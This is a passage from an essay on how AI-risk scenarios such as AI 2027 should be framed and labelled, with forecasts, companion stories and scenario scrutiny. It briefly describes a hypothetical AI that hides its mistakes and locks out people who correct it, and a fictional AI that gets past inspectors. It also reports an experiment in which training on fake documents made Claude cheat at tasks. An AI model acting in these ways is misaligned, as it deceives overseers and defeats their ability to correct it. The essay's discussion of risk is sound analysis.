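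A list of changes also shows critics where the plot is weakest. It may be wrong if the writer compiles it from memory, since people who write for an audience can misremember what they believed beforehand. Keeping the drafts and noting the reason for each change at the time takes almost no effort.

### Publish a companion story

The Heron story needs a companion with careless defenders and a mediocre attacker:

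> A company rushes out an AI system that has learned to hide its mistakes, and nobody reads its logs. After two years of running ports and banks, the system starts locking out anyone who tries to correct it, and the staff who could have done the work by hand left long ago.

By the writer's estimates, stories like this are twelve times as likely as stories like Heron's. Officials may find them easier to dismiss, but the remedies in them are cheaper.

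Some organisations publish sets of scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for officials who want to test their policies. In "Open Frontier", AI progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks, but many of the harms are hard to contain with security measures. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost everything while racing companies neglect safety. So the set includes a fairly weak AI that does a lot of damage without taking over, and none of the five summaries combines a brilliant AI with excellent defenders. The scenarios also assume no new action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policy to each and see what changes.

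The office built its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertain factors and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 set updates these and makes job losses a separate sixth factor. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors, kept nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question. That gave 512 combinations, which it filtered and grouped. The five scenarios in its *The future of AI* range from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion.

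A set of scenarios makes it harder to mistake one story for the future, but a reader can still mistake a scenario's share of the set for its probability. One of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios is a "Take-Off", which doesn't mean a 20% chance of one, because the experts voted for variety. The office says that estimating likelihoods was outside the scope of its report, and that the real future will mix elements of all five.

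Sets of scenarios are also slow to produce. The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, and the first British set didn't appear until 2025. Asking other people to write the companion scenarios takes less effort, but it hasn't worked very well so far. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative to *AI 2027*, but Lifland told AXRP that the entries weren't as exciting as the team had hoped. The team wrote a second ending itself, partly because it feared that a single ending would make it look too confident. In *Plan A*, a post written the day after *AI 2040* came out, Larsen (2026) again asks for a large set of competing scenarios, some predictive and some recommending a policy, including policies the team likes less than its own.

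### Have different people write the forecast and the appeal

Someone who will have to frighten officials about a risk is badly placed to estimate it beforehand. US intelligence agencies try to prevent this conflict with ICD 203, a rule that forbids analysts to shape their work for advocacy. A research group could ask outsiders to make the forecast, then publish it before anyone drafts the appeal and require the appeal to quote it.

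Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on AI risk, have tried something close to this. They brought together about 20 people, including AI experts, policy experts and professional forecasters, to estimate the chances of various AI developments and the effects of policies. Their report gives the median forecast for each question and warns that the numbers have only "low to moderate resilience", partly because an average of five or six people answered each one. FLI didn't set the probabilities alone, but it helped design the project, and a campaigner who chooses the questions can influence what a forecast seems to show.

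*AI 2027* divided the work differently. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that he had helped with the writing and publicity and could take no credit for the forecast. This let the forecasters concentrate on being right, but their work and his went into a single text, so a reader can't easily tell which details came from whom.

The separation is also hard to maintain. When a reader urged Daniel Kokotajlo to start a campaign, he answered that his skill was predicting the future and that "Other people are in fact doing advocacy". By September 2026 the project had published a one-page policy summary and Kokotajlo had testified before a US Senate subcommittee, according to Timewell. It would be odd for senators not to ask the forecasters what to do, or for the forecasters to refuse to answer. A small group may also have nobody else to send. If the same person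 must do both jobs, publishing the forecast first at least lets readers see whether the numbers change when the appeal appears.

### Register predictions and grade them

Nobody can grade the claim that Heron would win, but the writer can register predictions about the steps that come before. For example:

- By the end of 2028, no more than two of the five largest AI companies will let outside inspectors read their AI systems' logs every week (80%).
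- By the same date, an independent evaluator will report a model that recognises at least nine in ten of its safety tests (60%).

If a writer gives one prediction an 80% chance and another 60%, and only the first comes true, the Brier score is (0.2² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.20, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Two predictions are far too few to judge a forecaster, so the writer needs dozens.

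The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* in this way. It also worked with two other organisations on Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which analyses a survey of forecasts for the year ahead. Such exercises mostly cover AI's abilities. The Heron writer's first prediction is about the defenders, and it matters more here because the table assumes that 90% of companies are careless. If most companies let inspectors in by 2028, that figure is probably wrong.

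Grading forecasts takes researchers' time, and a bad score hurts their reputation. Grades also take longer to arrive than for EPSS, whose forecasts about software flaws can be checked after 30 days. A grade in 2029 won't help officials who must decide in 2027.

### The new front matter

With all six practices, the Heron story might begin like this:

> We wrote this story for officials who think that inspectors would catch any dangerous AI. It shows one way inspectors could fail, and is not a forecast. Three outside forecasters, who had no part in the story, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at 4%, 12% and 25%. In the 12% estimate, scenarios like this one account for 0.3 percentage points and careless companies for 9. If every company had inspectors as good as those in the story, that risk would fall to about 6%, so we recommend sending inspectors to all of them. In our first draft,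 nobody read the logs. We added inspectors after an official objected, then gave Heron, the story's AI, the abilities it needed to get past them. Our companion story is about a careless company with a mediocre AI. We have registered 30 predictions and will publish the results in January 2029.

This is longer than the story, and many readers will skip it. The writer should also have a version short enough to include with any excerpt, such as "Inspectors could fail, but companies without them are the bigger danger."

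### Scenario scrutiny

The recommendation in the front matter needs its own test. The AI Futures Project proposes "scenario scrutiny", in which anyone who recommends an AI policy tries to write a plausible story where the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests. Failing to write such a story is a warning sign.

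The exercise soon causes trouble when the writer applies it to the recommendation about inspectors. Suppose a law sends inspectors to every AI company in 2028. There aren't enough qualified people, so companies hire and pay their own. Those inspectors want to keep their jobs, so they report few problems. One company moves its servers to a country without the law. The writer has to go back and add a training programme in 2027, public funding for the inspectors, and a rule against buying from companies that avoid inspection.

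The project had a similar experience with *AI 2040*. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. Their post applies the same test to other people's ideas. Someone who wants to beat China to AGI has to say what America would do with its lead, and someone who wants to make AI companies legally liable for harm has to explain how liability would help in September 2027 of *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain must choose between using a model it doesn't trust and losing the race.

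Lifland said in the podcast that the team had tried for a while to write an ending to *AI 2027* that would still go well if alignment took longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find one that seemed realistic. Their failure is some evidence that such endings are hard to reach from that starting point.

A finished scenario is only limited evidence for a forecast. The project compares it to the blueprint a builder must submit with a bid, which is a reason to consider the builder but not to award the contract. The project also warns that readers may argue about details that don't matter, busy policymakers may not have time for a long story, and writers may become too attached to one future or grow more confident while still confused about parts they glossed over.

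Another problem is that writers judge their own scenarios. Krier thinks it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The project's team replies that it is very difficult to do so coherently, because ideas they liked kept turning out to contradict other parts of the plan. Both can be right, since checking for contradictions rules out some bad policies but still lets a writer choose convenient facts. For smaller policies, the team suggests a useful check, which is to ask how far the writer had to change their usual picture of the future before the policy made a difference, though a rival would probably answer more honestly than the writer.

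Scrutiny by incentives also has a gap, because people don't always act rationally. One commenter objected that leaders such as President Trump act on ego as well as national interest. The project answered that a plan may assume irrational behavior if the planner argues that it is likely.

### Will anyone read the label?

*AI 2027* gives reason for doubt. Its authors added their note about dates in November 2025 and released a new forecasting model in December, but the press coverage that followed was full of mistakes. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Inc., the Guardian and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several outlets compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than the actual shift in Kokotajlo's median for AGI, from 2028 to the end of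 2030. Some also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo, although the text next to the graph labelled them as Lifland's.

The team accepts part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. It changed the website so that the first numbers a visitor sees are Kokotajlo's. This was more practical than adding another label, because journalists who assume those numbers are his will now be right.

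The same approach works for stories. Lifland thinks the title *AI 2027* contributed to a focus on dates that the team hadn't anticipated. No note inside could have offset the title's effect. "How inspectors could fail" would be a safer title for the Heron story than "Heron 2032". Front matter is still worth including because the critics and officials' staff who read it can correct other people's misreadings.

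### Do careful warnings go unheard?

Wennerberg (2026) argues in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that AI safety researchers sound too calm for people to believe they mean what they say. Wennerberg quotes a long post by Buck Shlegeris, who saw a "maybe 20%" chance that AI misalignment would seriously disrupt ordinary life within a year, including by killing or enslaving people. Wennerberg thinks dry qualifiers obscured this warning, and contrasts it with the protest group Stop AI's posters, which read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". On this view, most people who believed in such a risk would panic, so charts and guarded language suggest that the researchers don't believe in it.

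It is fair to criticize where researchers put their caveats, but they should still include them. "We think there is a 12% chance that people lose control of the world by 2040" is short, frightening and honest, and the details can come later. It also helps to have different people write the forecast and the appeal, because the person writing the appeal can then be angry or afraid while quoting a forecast made by someone calmer.

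Wennerberg's evidence is a handful of posts and a laugh from the audience at a book talk, so it can't show that bolder warnings would persuade more people. It also concerns whether researchers seem sincere rather than whether they are persuasive. Wennerberg says nobody would accuse Stop AI of insincerity, but a passer-by can believe the protesters are sincere and still think they are wrong.

### Are the numbers good enough to print?

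A probability assigned to something that has never happened may be little more than a guess. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning, notes that AI experts disagree widely and that their answers change with the wording of the question. In one tournament on existential risks, experts and superforecasters debated for months, but their estimates of the risk from AI didn't converge. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities won't resolve deep uncertainty, where people don't know the range of possible outcomes.

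People who wrote a scenario together can still disagree about its risks. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, have each estimated the danger that remains if the world adopts something like Plan A. Greenblatt put it at 7%, Kokotajlo at roughly 15%, and Lifland at 28%. The highest estimate is four times the lowest, which is a large difference even though they were answering slightly different questions.

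That disagreement is a reason to print all three numbers. If a writer gives none, readers will supply their own. Officials can test a policy against five futures without probabilities, but they need at least rough ones to decide which future to spend money preparing for.

The share of the risk that comes from stories like Heron's can also be more reliable than the total. If the Heron writer has underestimated the risk from every kind of dangerous AI by half, the total doubles to 24%, but the share stays at 2.5%. The share depends much more on how many companies are careful, and it rises to about 16% if half of them are. That is useful to know because people can investigate how companies behave today, even though they can't investigate Heron.

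### Advocacy without a forecast

Some advocates will reply that they never meant to predict anything. A lawyer can argue honestly for a client without estimating the chance of winning, and a recommendation can be honest even if governments will probably ignore it. Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo described Plan A as a floor. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme, voters can ask whether it would turn out at least as well as Plan A without knowing how likely Plan A is to happen.

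This is right, so not every text needs all six practices. Which ones it needs depends on the conclusion the writer wants readers to draw. A writer who only wants to show that inspectors can fail needs to state that purpose and make sure that every step could work, but can leave out the probability. Someone who hopes that officials will finish the Heron story believing that the risk is high is using it as evidence about likelihood, and should give them a forecast too.

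### Teaching AIs to misbehave

Published scenarios could also do harm that labels for human readers wouldn't prevent. AI systems learn from text on the internet, so stories about treacherous AIs might teach them to be treacherous. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often cheats at its tasks. Claude cheated more after this training.

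The project replies that further training aimed at the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating, and that the experiment made the documents far more prominent than a story would be among everything else on the internet. It expects the later stages of training, in which companies reward particular behaviour, to matter more than anything a model has read. It calls one more scenario "a drop in the ocean" but admits that a model might identify with a story that turned out to be eerily accurate. If the problem proves serious, AI companies can leave such stories out of their training data, and clear front matter would make the stories easier to find.
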